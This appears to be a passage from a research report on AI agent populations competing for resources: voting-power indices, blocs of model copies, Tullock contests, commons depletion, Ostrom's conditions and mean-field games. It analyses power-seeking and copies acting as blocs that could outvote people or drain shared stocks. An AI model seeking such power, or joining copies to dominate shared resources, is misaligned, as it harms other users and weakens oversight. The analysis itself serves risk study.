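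Felsenthal and Machover object that this assumption makes voters act "like identical clones", so the index no longer measures the power voters have when nothing is known about them. But the assumption may be the more realistic one for AI agents. A bloc of 100 agents is very powerful if the other 10,000 vote independently, but nearly powerless if the others share a tendency to vote yes or no that varies from one proposal to the next.

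### Copies as an unplanned bloc

Human voters usually need an agreement, or party discipline, to vote as a bloc. *Voting Power and Voting Blocs* (Leech and Leech, 2004) assumes that the members of its hypothetical legislature are motivated by the pursuit of voting power. Copies of a model don't need that motive to vote as a bloc. If they have the same training and read the same proposal, they may all vote the same way without communicating, much as copies made the same choices in the experiments on correlation. Voting-power indices measure a bloc's power in the same way whatever the reason its members vote together.

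A group of agents that lean slightly the same way can have about as much influence as a smaller united bloc. Suppose, as in the earlier example of a weak lean, that 1,000 copies each vote for a proposal independently with probability 55%. On average they cast 550 votes for it and 450 against, and the margin of 100 is the same as if 100 agents all voted for it. If 10,000 other people vote at random, as in Penrose's model, the proposal passes about 83% of the time with the copies and 84% with the united bloc. This calculation assumes that all the copies lean the same way on the proposal.

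A bloc of copies can be influential without any individual copy being powerful, because a single copy that voted differently would almost never change the result. The developer might have the bloc's influence if it could predict how a change in training would affect the votes. If it couldn't, the copies would still decide many results together, without anyone directing how they vote.

Blocs also affect the voters outside them. Gelman and Katz prove that, under random voting, coalitions increase their members' chance of being decisive but lower the population's average chance. If all 10,100 agents vote independently, each is decisive about 0.8% of the time. Suppose 100 of them instead hold an internal majority vote and all follow the result. Each member's chance rises to about 5%, while each outsider's chance and the population average both fall to about 0.5%. A person voting alongside the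 agents would be an outsider.

A large bloc can lose power when a rival bloc forms. Suppose one bloc has a third of the votes and the rest belong to many small voters. The bloc then has half of the Shapley–Shubik power. If another third of the votes forms a second bloc, each bloc has only a quarter of the power, and the small voters have half of it with the remaining third of the votes. Shapley and Shubik noticed that two equal large interests give small holders an advantage per share, and inferred that the arrangement was highly unstable. If the two blocs merged, they would have two-thirds of the votes and all the power.

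### What the indices require

To calculate a voting-power index, we need to know which combinations of agents can bring about a result. Many shared resources have no fixed set of such combinations. For example, an agent may get computing time by paying more, joining a queue earlier or holding the right permission.

Where agents do vote, a bloc's power depends on the approval threshold as well as the number of votes. If the vote with 10,100 agents required 60% approval, the bloc of 100 would have almost no power in Penrose's model, but almost no proposal would pass either. More moderate changes to the threshold can be useful. Petróczy found that the Banzhaf shares of the International Monetary Fund's 191 members match their voting weights most closely at a threshold of 58% or 59%. An administrator who can't control how many agents each company runs might still be able to adjust the threshold.

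The indices also assume a fixed set of voters, which is a strong assumption for software that can be copied. If every new copy gets a vote, a company that doubles its bloc from 100 to 200 is decisive about 95% of the time instead of 68%. Splitting a fixed number of votes among more agents has a more limited effect. *Values of Large Games, I* proves that when a block of votes is divided among many players, the value of the game to the other players approaches a limit as the largest fragment shrinks. Tying votes to something that copying can't multiply would therefore matter more than limiting the number of agents.

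The indices also depend on how likely each coalition is assumed to be. The Banzhaf index treats all coalitions as equally likely. *Voting Power and Proportional Representation* explains that the Shapley–Shubik index treats all coalition sizes as equally likely, and all coalitions of the same size as equally likely. Kurz and Napel (2018), in *The roll call interpretation of the Shapley value*, find that this index equals the probability of casting the pivotal vote only if votes are exchangeable, meaning that swapping voters doesn't change the probability of any pattern of votes.

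A mixed population of AI agents probably meets neither assumption. Two copies of the same model are likely to agree more often than copies of different models, so swapping agents between models would change the probabilities. Treating each model's copies as one voter helps only if they always agree.

Nobody seems to have used either index in 2025 or 2026 to measure the power of AI agents in a group. *InfluenceNet* (2025) trains neural networks to predict both indices for abstract agents, because exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as agents are added. It labels its training data by sampling 10,000 random coalitions. The method could be useful for large populations, but its agents are only entries in a voting rule. Researchers have reinvented these measures several times, so someone may have applied them to AI agents under another name.

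In a direct test, researchers would record how agents vote on many proposals, then replace the index's assumption of random voting with the observed pattern, including correlations between models. They could then calculate how often changing all of one model's votes would reverse the result. They would also need to vary the prompts, because copies that agree on one set of proposals may disagree on another.

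### Power before preferences

Critics object that the indices ignore what voters want. Suppose A and B always agree in the vote with weights of 50, 49 and 1. C then never decides anything, although it has the same index as B. Petróczy describes indices by Aleskerov and colleagues that account for which IMF members are willing to form coalitions. At a threshold of 85%, these indices rank the group of countries led by the Netherlands above the United States, unlike the classical indices.

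The usual reply is that the indices measure the power a rule gives its voters before anyone knows their preferences. Shapley and Shubik wanted to help designers find hidden bias in a legislature before it began work. Penrose argued that an elected representative's future decisions are hard to predict, so voting is more random than it seems to the voter.

This reply is convincing when the rule being designed will outlast the current models. It is a much weaker reason to use the indices to predict what a particular group will do, since researchers can run the agents on thousands of test proposals and see how they vote.

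POWER also averages over what we don't know, but this is the agent's own goals rather than the other voters' choices, as in Penrose's measure. Stavrianos's definition lets us combine the two. Suppose a voter receives 1 if its preferred result occurs and 0 otherwise, is equally likely to prefer either result, and faces others who vote at random. Its best action is to vote for what it prefers, so its POWER is its chance of being on the winning side, 1/2 + ψ/2. For the three companies, this gives 7/8, 5/8 and 5/8.

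Thorstad's objection that counting goals doesn't show how probable they are therefore applies to counting coalitions too. In the vote with 10,100 agents, the bloc of 100 has POWER of 0.84 if the other 10,000 vote at random. If each of them instead has an independent 60% chance of approving a particular proposal, the bloc can almost never change the result. Its POWER on that proposal falls to about 0.5, even though the voting rule and the bloc's number of votes are the same.

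## Competition for finite resources

When no vote decides who gets a resource, an agent can get computing time or a place in a queue only if other agents leave some available. A resource is rival if one agent's use leaves less for the others. Electricity and computing time are rival, but software that everyone can copy is not.

In the single-agent theorems, an option's value is what it would give an agent with no competitors. When one agent's use of a resource leaves less for others, the value of options that draw on it depends on how many other agents choose them, so the state alone no longer determines an agent's power. For example, an account on a shared server may allow an agent to do a lot at night, when few others are using the server, and very little at noon, when many are.

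### A crowded fork

The earlier fork had one outcome on the left and two on the right. Suppose the outcomes are now three servers, 900 agents are at the fork, and the agents on each server split its reward equally. The calculations that follow are illustrations, not published results.

Suppose first that the agents are copies with the same goal, which gives the left server a reward of 0.5 and the two right servers rewards of 1 and 0.3. A lone agent would go right and collect the reward of 1. If all 900 copies did this, each would get about 0.001, while a copy that switched to the left server would get the full 0.5. At the Nash equilibrium, 250 copies are on the left server, 500 are on the right server with a reward of 1, and 150 are on the one with a reward of 0.3. Each copy gets 0.002, so going right is worth no more than going left.

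The same is true of any other goal. If the rewards are *x*, *y* and *z*, each server attracts copies in proportion to its reward, and every copy gets about (x + y + z)/900. If the rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, both branches have a POWER of about 0.0017. For a lone agent, the left branch has a POWER of 1/2 and the right branch 2/3, so crowding removes the advantage of having more options.

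If the agents have independent goals instead, each goes to its own favourite server. About 300 agents end up on each server, and two-thirds of all agents still go right. The right branch keeps its relative advantage, but the average difference between the branches falls from 1/6 to about 0.0006. A newcomer with λ = 0.2 would go right about 50.003% of the time.

Real agents don't always spread out this well. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had language-model agents choose between a server that could process six jobs per round and one that could process two. In one test, nine agents learned that the larger server was working again after a failure. In all 24 groups of Claude Haiku 5.5 agents that also knew how the server could recover, every agent chose the larger server. Each group finished six jobs,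 when using both servers would have finished eight. An agent that expected the others to choose the larger server could have chosen the smaller one and been certain of success, instead of having a 6/9 chance.

Sharing more information can make crowding worse. In another test, 16 copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round. All 16 chose the larger server, which rejected ten of them. Those ten all switched to the smaller server, and the eight still waiting after that all switched back. When Ezaki and colleagues hid the counts, the copies finished sooner. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) describes the same pattern in older research on congestion, where agents that reason alike alternate between overusing and underusing a resource.

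### The Tullock contest

At the fork, crowding only reduces each agent's share. Agents may also spend resources to get ahead of one another, for example by preparing longer applications or sending repeated requests. The economist Gordon Tullock introduced the standard model of this kind of competition in 1980.

In the Tullock contest, N equal agents compete for a prize worth V. Each agent chooses how much to spend, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If an agent spends *x* and the others spend X in total, its expected gain is

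V · x/(x + X) − x.

Spending slightly more is worthwhile as long as each extra unit adds more than 1 to the expected prize. The agent therefore stops where V · X/(x + X)² = 1. In a symmetric equilibrium everyone spends the same amount, so X = (N − 1)x, and solving for *x* gives

x = V(N − 1)/N².

Total spending is N times this, or V(N − 1)/N. Each agent wins V/N on average and keeps V/N − V(N − 1)/N² = V/N². Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, proves for a more general version that this equilibrium is unique. For a prize of 100, the amounts are:

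| Number of agents | Each spends | Total spending | Each keeps on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 0.0001 |

With ten agents instead of two, each agent's average winnings are a fifth as large, but what it keeps after spending is only a twenty-fifth as large. Each agent has less to gain and spends less, while the total spent on rivalry grows. With 1,000 agents, the population uses up almost the whole prize, but each agent spends only a tenth of a unit, so an auditor who examined one agent might conclude that there was no problem. If an administrator drew lots instead, every agent would have the same chance of winning and spend nothing.

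How much agents spend depends on the contest's rules. Corchón also covers contests where an agent's chance of winning is proportional to x^ε. With ε between 0 and 1, total spending is ε times as large as in the basic contest, so at ε = 0.2, ten agents would spend 18 in total and keep 8.2 each. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) shows that if agents move one after another, even a few of them can spend almost the whole value of the prize. Spending is not always wasteful, however. If the agents pay their bids to the owner of a data centre, the owner could use the money to buy more servers.

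A contest attracts fewer agents when their alternatives are worth more. Agents that could earn 1 elsewhere would enter a contest for a prize of 100 only until there were ten of them, because an eleventh would leave each with about 0.83. For 1,000 agents to enter, their alternatives could be worth no more than 0.0001. Software that would otherwise sit idle is more likely than people to have alternatives worth that little.

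Total spending also depends on whether copies compete with one another. Suppose two companies each run five agents. If each company sets its agents' total spending, the contest has two players, who spend 50 in total. If every agent tries only to increase its own budget, the contest has ten players, who spend 90 in total. Agents that act together would waste less, but they would also be better able to exclude others.

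### Stocks that can run out

Agents that share a commons, such as a fishery, can destroy the stock by overusing it, whereas the prize in a contest survives whatever the agents do. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of AI agents that manage energy systems and draw water from the same reservoir. Each agent acts reasonably for its own task, but together they can empty the reservoir.

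An agent has much less reason to keep an option open if others can take it, and this can reverse the single-agent prediction. In the earlier example of the computing budget, using it later was worth 1.215 to a far-sighted agent and using it now was worth 0.9. If two such agents share the budget and would split the later reward equally, waiting is worth only about 0.61 to each, so each does better to use the budget immediately.

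*Impact of resource availability and conformity effect on sustainability of common-pool resources* (2023) uses a common model of a renewable stock. In each round, a stock of size R grows by

T · R(1 − R/K),

where K is the largest stock the environment can hold and T is the growth rate. With K = 1,000 and T = 0.21, growth is greatest when the stock is half full, at 52.5 units per round. Suppose 100 agents each take either one unit or nothing in every round. If they take a unit half the time, the stock settles at about 610. If they take one 55% of the time, they remove more than can ever grow back, and a full stock runs out after about 120 rounds.

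An administrator could close surplus accounts at any time, but here the stock would still run out if the agents returned to 50% only after it had fallen below about 390.

Some commons are less fragile. *The Social and Ecological Determinants of Common Pool Resource Sustainability* describes a model in which self-interested users preserve the resource indefinitely if it regrows fast enough. In laboratory tests, groups needed both favourable growth and enough people willing to follow a rule that left them worse off.

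Most resources the agents need in the opening case are not commons in this sense. An overloaded server works again once its queue clears, and many organisations reset computing credits every day or month. But overuse can reduce what is available until then. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) simulates five agents sharing a server that cuts everyone's allocation if their combined requests exceed a threshold.

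Non-rival goods are at the other extreme. If 1,000 agents copy a useful script, each has the whole script, and the single-agent reasoning needs little change. Other goods fall in between. A script may be free to copy but need scarce computing time to run, and information about a bargain loses value as more agents act on it. Corchón describes a model in which a prize is worth V/n^α to each of the *n* members of the winning group, where α is 0 for a favourable law and 1 for a sum of money.

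### Ostrom's conditions and agents that can be copied

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared commons that lasted for generations with others that failed. Her chapter in *Property Rights and Land Policies* (Ingram and Hong, 2009) reviews the eight conditions she found in the lasting ones. It also covers 33 later studies, of which 24 moderately or strongly supported the conditions and one strongly challenged them. These studies concern forests, fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems, so applying them to AI agents is speculative. The second column of the table is an inference about what would happen if each agent had its own right to use the resource.

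| Ostrom's condition | Effect of copying agents |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries for the resource and its users | Fails, because one user can become a thousand |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | Fails if every copy gets an equal share |
| Most users can help change the rules | Fails in practice, because copies can outvote everyone else |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Weaker, because copies may overlook the same things |
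| Penalties that start small and increase | Fails, because a new copy has a clean record |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Little direct effect |
| Governments accept the users' right to organise | Little direct effect |
| Several layers of organisation for large resources | Little direct effect |

Ostrom explains that clear boundaries help people who share a resource trust one another. Someone who limits her own use wants to know that strangers won't take what she leaves. She couldn't be sure of that if any user could add 1,000 copies overnight.

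Ostrom was surprised that the first penalty was often too small to make breaking the rules unprofitable. She concluded that it worked mainly by showing the offender that others had noticed. But an agent that remembers nothing after an hour, like those that edited the public wiki, can't learn from a warning.

Giving the rights to the companies that run the agents would remedy all four failures. A company that made 1,000 copies of an agent would then still have one share, one vote and one record of violations. Companies could register subsidiaries to get around this, but that is slower and more expensive than copying software.

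Ostrom also distinguishes the right to use a resource from the rights to manage it, exclude others and sell one's rights. An agent with an account usually has only the right to use the resource. In the fisheries she describes, users who also had management rights could organise themselves, and the right to exclude others helped further. The right to sell was less important, so companies sharing a resource might not need tradable permits.

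### Do weak optimizers use less?

Weak optimization can lead to restraint. If the agents in the stock example were short-sighted but optimal, each would take a unit in every round and the stock would run out after about 16 rounds. With the 55% lean, the stock still runs out, but after about 120 rounds.

Small stakes also weaken the incentive to compete. Suppose an agent with λ = 0.2 can either spend the equilibrium amount in a Tullock contest for a prize of 100 or stay out, and all its rivals spend that amount. It enters 99% of the time against one rival and 55% against nine. Against 99 rivals, it has almost nothing to gain but still enters 50.05% of the time.

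Noise moves choices towards the middle of the available range, so it reduces resource use when the best choice is to take as much as possible. But in a crowded contest, the best choice is to spend very little, and agents can't spend less than nothing, so their mistakes are mostly overspending. *Bounded rationality and group size in Tullock contests* (Lim, Matros and Turocy, 2013) applies the logit rule to this contest. At λ = 0, agents spend half their budgets on average, and spending falls towards the Nash equilibrium as λ rises.

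This effect can be very large when agents have ample budgets. If 1,000 agents with λ = 0.2 compete for a prize of 100, the logit rule implies that each spends about 5.1 on average, for a total of about 5,100, or 51 times the value of the prize. A tight spending limit, such as 0.1 per agent, would prevent this by capping the total at 100, the value of the prize.

Lim and colleagues found a milder version of this effect in people. Their participants had $12 each and competed for a $10 prize in groups of two, four or nine. At the Nash equilibrium, each member of a nine-person group would have spent about $0.99, but on average they spent about $3.26, or $29.35 per group. Individual spending did not differ significantly between group sizes, so the total rose with the number of players. Participants who changed their spending moved in the more profitable direction 65% of the time in pairs, but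 only 49% of the time in groups of nine.

Systematic errors have different effects from noise. *Overconfidence in Tullock contests* (2025) models players who overestimate the effect of their own spending, and finds that the effect on total spending depends on the number of players. For example, if everyone in the basic contest for a prize of 100 thinks their own spending counts double, two agents would spend about 22 each instead of 25, but ten would spend about 15 each instead of 9, for a total of about 150, which exceeds the value of the prize.

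How much agents spend also depends on how developers select them. Leininger, in *Is it really Overdissipation?*, notes that a contest with finitely many players can't use up the whole prize in a Nash equilibrium where nobody randomises, but can if evolution selects the players' behaviour. If developers copy whichever agents do better than their rivals, an agent can benefit from a loss when its rivals lose more. Agents that maximise this relative advantage each spend V/N in the basic contest, so their average net gain is zero.

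In a commons, the main danger is that agents ignore their effect on others. If 1,000 agents share a stock equally, an agent that takes one unit gets all of it but bears only a thousandth of the later loss. *Cooperation, Competition, and Common Pool Resources in Mean Field Games* (2025) notes that overuse is a particular risk when individuals think their influence is negligible. Weak optimization doesn't correct this. *The madness of people* (2023) studies users who follow the logit rule, a noisy form of optimization, while their choices change the environment. The resource may collapse or repeatedly decline and recover, depending on conditions.

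In one experiment, less sophisticated agents were safer only when a shared resource was scarce. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, had seven small language models repeatedly decide whether to use the resource. Agents that made independent random choices overloaded it least when it could serve fewer than about half of them, but populations of diverse models that adapted to their results did better when it could serve more.

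But the random agents did well because Johnson had set their probability of using the resource to match its capacity. If the resource can serve two of seven agents and each uses it with probability 2/7, they overload it about 32% of the time. With a probability of 1/2, they would overload it about 77% of the time.

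## Mean-field models of very large populations

Four agents in the maze with blocking had 755,160 joint states, so we can't predict what thousands of interacting agents will do by tracking each one. Mean-field games simplify the problem by having each agent respond to the share of agents in each state, called the population distribution, and ignore which agent is where. Similarly, a driver can pick a route based on the traffic she expects without knowing who else will be on the road.

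Two groups developed the theory independently. Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006), in *Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games*, considered systems in which no single agent has much effect on another, but the population as a whole does. They looked for strategies that are each a best response to the population's combined effect and that together produce that effect. Lasry and Lions (2007), in *Mean field games*, described games with very many rational players who each see only aggregate information, such as a price, that results from everyone's actions. In the driver's case, the routes people choose in response to the traffic they expect must produce that traffic.

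### A fixed point in four steps

Cui and Koeppl (2021), in *Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the equilibrium for finitely many states, actions and time steps. Let μₜ(s) be the share of agents in state *s* at time *t*. We can test for an equilibrium as follows:

1. Guess the shares μₜ for every time step.
2. Treat the guess as fixed. A single representative agent then faces an MDP with transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a, μₜ) and rewards r(s, a, μₜ). Find an optimal policy π for this MDP.
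3. Let every agent follow π, and calculate the shares that result: μₜ₊₁(s′) = Σ μₜ(s) πₜ(a | s) p(s′ | s, a, μₜ), where the sum covers all states *s* and actions *a*.
4. If these shares equal the guess, π and μ form a mean-field equilibrium.

The second step turns the game back into the kind of environment the single-agent theorems cover. If the shares also stay constant over time, Turner and colleagues' results should apply to any one agent, as long as the environment has the symmetry they require. This is an inference from the definitions, not a published theorem. Crowding can destroy the symmetry. If one of two otherwise identical servers is nearly full, an agent that tries to use it usually fails, so swapping the servers no longer turns one set of paths into the other. The theorems would also cover only one agent's goal at a time, because permuting everyone's goals changes the population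 and therefore the environment each agent faces.

### One equilibrium or several

Cui and Koeppl prove that at least one equilibrium exists if rewards and transition probabilities change continuously with the population. There may be more than one, and they give the example of a herd of hunting animals that could settle on any of several hunting grounds, because each animal does best where the others are.

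A condition from Lasry and Lions excludes this kind of attraction. In its simplest form, transitions don't depend on the population, and part of the reward, r(s, μ), depends on how the population is spread over the states. The equilibrium is unique if, for any two different distributions μ and μ′,

Σ [r(s, μ) − r(s, μ′)] · [μ(s) − μ′(s)] < 0.

Roughly, states become less rewarding as more agents occupy them. Rival resources tend to satisfy this condition, while populations that follow the majority don't.

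Even a unique equilibrium can be hard to reach. In another of Cui and Koeppl's examples, many agents go left or right, and each is penalized in proportion to the number that chose the same side. The only equilibrium is an even split. But if everyone expects 51% to go left, everyone's best response is to go right, and if they then expect everyone to go right, they all go left. The 16 copies of GPT-6 Luna that switched together between two servers behaved the same way.

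Convergence is guaranteed if steps 2 and 3 form a contraction, meaning that they always bring two different guesses closer together. Repeating the steps from any starting point then leads to the only equilibrium. Cui and Koeppl prove that the steps cannot form a contraction in a finite game if agents always pick from a finite set of best policies, except in the trivial case where the guess makes no difference to the result. A tiny change in the population can switch the best response from one action to another, and the whole population then switches too.

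### How many agents are enough?

A mean-field equilibrium describes infinitely many agents, but Cui and Koeppl prove that it is also an approximate Nash equilibrium for a finite population. For any tolerance, no agent in a large enough population could gain more than the tolerance by changing its own policy. *Probabilistic approach to finite state mean field games* (2017) bounds this gain by C/√N in its continuous-time games, where N is the number of players and C is a constant. The bound has this form because the share of agents that take an action varies by chance by about 1/√N, as in the earlier formula for a lean among independent agents.

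Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, find an upper bound that also shrinks as 1/√N, but its constant can grow exponentially with the number of steps, H. They prove that this growth is sometimes unavoidable. In the worst case, the mean-field solution stays far from an equilibrium of the real game until N is on the order of 2^H, which is about a thousand agents for 10 steps, a million for 20 and a billion for 30.

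In games that never end, the worst-case error of mean-field models shrinks no faster than N raised to the power log₂ γ, where N is the number of agents and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.5, that is 1/N. With γ = 0.99, going from a thousand agents to a million lowers the bound by only about 10%. The power-seeking theorems are most informative about far-sighted agents, for which mean-field models can be least accurate. Yardim and colleagues obtain much better bounds when differences between two populations that follow the same policy never grow over time. The worst case therefore need not apply to a system such as a server whose queue clears every night.

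They also prove that finding a mean-field equilibrium can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium among N players, and most computer scientists expect that problem to have no fast general method. If a computer can't find the equilibrium in a reasonable time, we have little reason to assume that a population of agents will.

### Equilibrium among weak optimizers

The definition so far assumes optimal agents. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) replaces best responses with noisy ones. In a quantal response equilibrium, every player chooses better options more often, following a statistical rule such as the logit rule, and takes into account that the other players choose noisily too. As the logit rule's parameter λ grows, choices become less noisy and the equilibrium approaches some of the game's Nash equilibria.

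*EvoQRE* (2026) states the definition of quantal response equilibrium for games with many steps. It calculates an action's value by assuming that all players, including the one acting, will keep choosing noisily. The agent at the earlier fork made the same assumption when it expected to choose weakly later. *Bounded Rationality Equilibrium Learning in Mean Field Games* (2024) extends quantal response equilibrium to mean-field games, where noisy agents respond to the population instead of to particular opponents.

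Without further assumptions about the noise, quantal response equilibrium can reproduce any pattern of behaviour in any one-round game, as Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) prove in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*. A good fit to AI agents' choices would therefore be little evidence for the model by itself. A stricter test would measure λ in one game and use it to predict choices in another.

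### A crowded resource

Suppose that each of very many agents chooses between a contested resource and an alternative worth 0. The contested resource is worth 1 to an agent that has it to itself, and 1 − m if a share *m* of the population chooses it. If all the agents follow the logit rule, the equilibrium share satisfies

m = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(1 − m))).

The right-hand side falls as *m* rises, so the equation has exactly one solution for each λ. This case is an illustration, not a published result. The average reward in the last column is m(1 − m), because a share *m* of the agents get 1 − m each and the rest get 0.

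| Optimization strength | Share without crowding | Share with crowding | Average reward with crowding |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.249 |
| λ = 1 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.240 |
| λ = 10 | nearly 1 | 0.84 | 0.137 |
| Optimal choice | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Crowding cuts the weakest agents' lean toward the contested resource from 5 percentage points above an even split to just over 2. But it can't reverse the lean in this example, because at an even split the contested resource is still worth 1/2 more than the alternative, so more than half of the agents choose it.

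A higher crowding penalty can cancel the agents' lean toward the contested resource. If the resource is worth 1 − *cm* when a fraction *m* of agents choose it, its advantage at an even split is 1 − *c*/2. This is zero when *c* = 2, so the agents split evenly whatever their optimization strength λ. If *c* is above 2, most of them avoid the resource. With *c* = 3, about 43% choose it at λ = 1, and exactly a third choose it if they are optimal.

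The average reward falls as the agents become better optimizers. The highest possible average is 0.25, which requires an even split between the resource and the alternative. Agents with λ = 0.2 come very close to this average without aiming for it. Optimal agents keep moving to the resource until it is worth no more than the alternative, so they all get 0.

### Noise makes equilibria easier to reach

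Suppose every agent responds each day to the previous day's share. At λ = 1, the share settles near 0.60 within a few days. At λ = 10, it ends up alternating between about 0.52 and 0.99, although the only equilibrium is 0.84. The two cases differ because a small change in one day's share changes the next day's by up to λ/4 times as much. When λ is below 4, such changes shrink every day and the process is a contraction.

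Noise can also remove extra equilibria. In De Marzo and colleagues' formula, a population can get stuck on either opinion when the majority's influence β is 1.5. A β below 1 guarantees a single equilibrium, by the same reasoning as for λ.

Entropy regularisation extends this approach to games with many steps. It adds to each agent's reward a temperature δ times the entropy of its choice probabilities, which is highest when the agent picks all its actions equally often. The best policy is then a logit rule with λ = 1/δ. Akbaş, Saldı and colleagues (2026) prove in *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* that steps 2 and 3 become a contraction if the temperature is high enough and two other conditions hold. First, rewards and transitions must change smoothly with the population. Second, a large enough part of the next state's probabilities must be the same whatever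 the agent does and wherever the others are, so that the effect of past states fades.

Their example is a network with a reliable, expensive route and a cheap one that gets worse as more users have bad connections. The guarantee requires a temperature above about 0.793 (λ below about 1.26). At a temperature of 2, each repetition of the steps removes at least 29% of the remaining error, and the calculation converged after 20 repetitions. At the equilibrium, 24% of users have a bad connection, and they choose the reliable route 48.1% of the time, compared with 47.2% for users with a good connection. The guarantee therefore covers agents that, like weak optimizers, barely respond to their situation. The temperature threshold is a sufficient condition, so the calculation may also converge for stronger optimizers.

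Less noise than this can increase the number of equilibria. According to *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria* (2023), games with a single Nash equilibrium, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, can have several logit equilibria at intermediate values of λ.

Slower adjustment is an alternative to more noise. If only half of the agents in the crowding example reconsider each day, the share settles at 0.84 even at λ = 10. Many learning methods for mean-field games work similarly. In fictitious play, agents respond to the average of all past populations instead of the latest one. Online mirror descent adds up each action's value over all past rounds before applying a logit rule. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (Guo and Laurière, 2026) describes another approach, which treats the search for an equilibrium as an optimization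 problem, much as a linear program can find the best policy for an MDP.

Recent work applies these methods to a wider range of games. *Learning controls in mean field games* (2026) extends fictitious play to games where the effect of an agent's own action can't be separated from that of the population. *Solving Continuous Mean Field Games* (2025) combines fictitious play with deep reinforcement learning. Its bound on how much an agent could still gain by deviating is the sum of the errors in the best responses, the averaged policy and the model of the population. These results don't show that deployed AI agents learn by such methods.

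### What the noise costs

Noise introduces an error for researchers who want the equilibrium of optimal agents. In the crowding example, an agent that switched to always choosing the contested resource would gain (1 − m)², which is 0.16 at λ = 1 and 0.03 at λ = 10. Cui and Koeppl prove that a high enough temperature guarantees convergence and that a low enough one gives an approximate Nash equilibrium of a large finite game. No single temperature is guaranteed to do both, although they often found one that did in their experiments. Yardim and colleagues add that the available guarantees for stationary games require so much regularisation that the error doesn't vanish.

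This objection matters less for a population of weak optimizers, because the noise is part of their behaviour. If the agents choose with λ = 0.2, an equilibrium at λ = 0.2 is the right prediction. The greater danger is that the modeller assumes the wrong kind of noise.

The fork with one outcome on the left and two on the right shows how much this can matter. With entropy regularisation, an agent that goes right also expects an entropy bonus of up to δ ln 2 from its second choice. At λ = 0.2 this maximum is about 3.5, while the outcomes are worth at most 1. The bonus raises the average probability of going right to exactly 2/3 for every λ above 0. Under quantal response equilibrium, the same agent goes right only 50.04% of the time at λ = 0.2.

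So a researcher who modelled weak optimizers by entropy regularisation could find a strong preference for keeping options open that came from her choice of model. Cui and Koeppl analyse two alternatives that avoid most of this effect. One applies the logit rule to ordinary optimal values, which gives 50.8% at the fork. The other penalises an agent for departing from a reference policy. If the reference policy picks every available action equally often, having more actions brings no bonus, and the lean at the fork shrinks to about λ²/192.

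### One large player among many small ones

In a standard mean-field game, no agent can change the population's behaviour alone. This assumption doesn't fit a government that sets rules for every agent, or a developer whose model runs a large share of them. *Finite State Mean Field Games with Major and Minor Players* (2016) adds a major player whose influence does not vanish as the population grows. The major player's situation and costs depend on the distribution of the minor players. The equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium for all players, including the major one. A model of computer owners facing cyber attacks prompted the work.

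In *Learning Discrete-Time Major-Minor Mean Field Games*, Cui, Dayanıklı and colleagues (2023) developed a discrete-time version that agents can learn by fictitious play. In an ordinary mean-field game, random events that affect individual agents average out, so the population follows a predictable path. A random event that affects the major player affects all the minor players at once, so the population's path becomes random too. Their model also covers random events in a shared environment, which makes it a better starting point for modelling copies that all react to the same input.

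In the crowding example, a major player such as a government could charge a fee *f* for the contested resource, making it worth 1 − m − f. A fee of 0.5 leads to an even split for every λ. If the agents were optimal, this fee would raise total welfare, because each agent would still get 0 but the government would collect 0.25 per agent.

A private owner of the resource who wanted to maximize revenue would also charge optimal agents 0.5. The owner would charge weak optimizers at λ = 1 about 1.67, which is more than the resource could ever be worth, and about 28% of them would still choose the resource by mistake. The owner would collect about 0.47 per agent, and the average agent would lose about 0.27. A limit on what each agent could spend would prevent this, as in the Tullock contest. These figures assume that the owner commits to a fee before the agents choose, whereas the 2016 paper studies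 equilibria in which nobody moves first.

A developer can instead change its own agents. Suppose that, at λ = 10, it runs 40% of the population and retrains its agents to choose at random. If the other agents didn't react, the share of the population using the contested resource would fall from 84% to 70%. But a less crowded resource is more attractive, so the share of the other agents using it rises from 84% to 92%, and the total falls only to 75%. Their response undoes more than a third of the reduction. At λ = 1 it would undo about an eighth, because weak optimizers hardly respond to reduced crowding.

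### Identity and coalitions

Mean-field games also treat agents as interchangeable. Yardim and colleagues explain that all players must face the same rules, and only the number of agents in each state may matter. Huang and colleagues relax this by allowing a fixed number of classes, each with its own dynamics and a stable share of the population. An economy with thousands of copies of five models could fit that description, but not one where a few agents approve everyone else's requests, because those agents' identities matter.

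The equilibrium also does not account for coalitions, since it only rules out gains for an agent that deviates alone. If the agents in the crowding example are optimal, none can get more than 0 by switching alone, but each would average 0.25 if they all agreed to flip a coin. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), a method for training thousands of agents, mainly searches for one common policy that maximizes the whole group's reward, and treats the equilibrium of self-interested agents as a separate goal. A company that trains all its copies together may also be maximizing the group's reward, in which case a mean-field game would predict too much crowding among them. If the copies then acted together against outsiders, they would be a major player.

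### Populations of language models

*MF-LLM* (2025) borrows the structure of mean-field games to simulate large groups with language models. Its mean field is a text that summarises what the population has been doing. Each simulated person acts after reading this text and a description of their own state. Another language model then updates the text to reflect the new actions. The text starts empty, and the model updates it with real actions during a warm-up phase, then with simulated ones.

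This resembles the third step of the definition, in which the population's behaviour produces the next distribution. But the simulation doesn't search for a point where expectations and behaviour match. Its agents also have no reward function to optimise, so the theorems about existence, uniqueness and accuracy don't apply to it.

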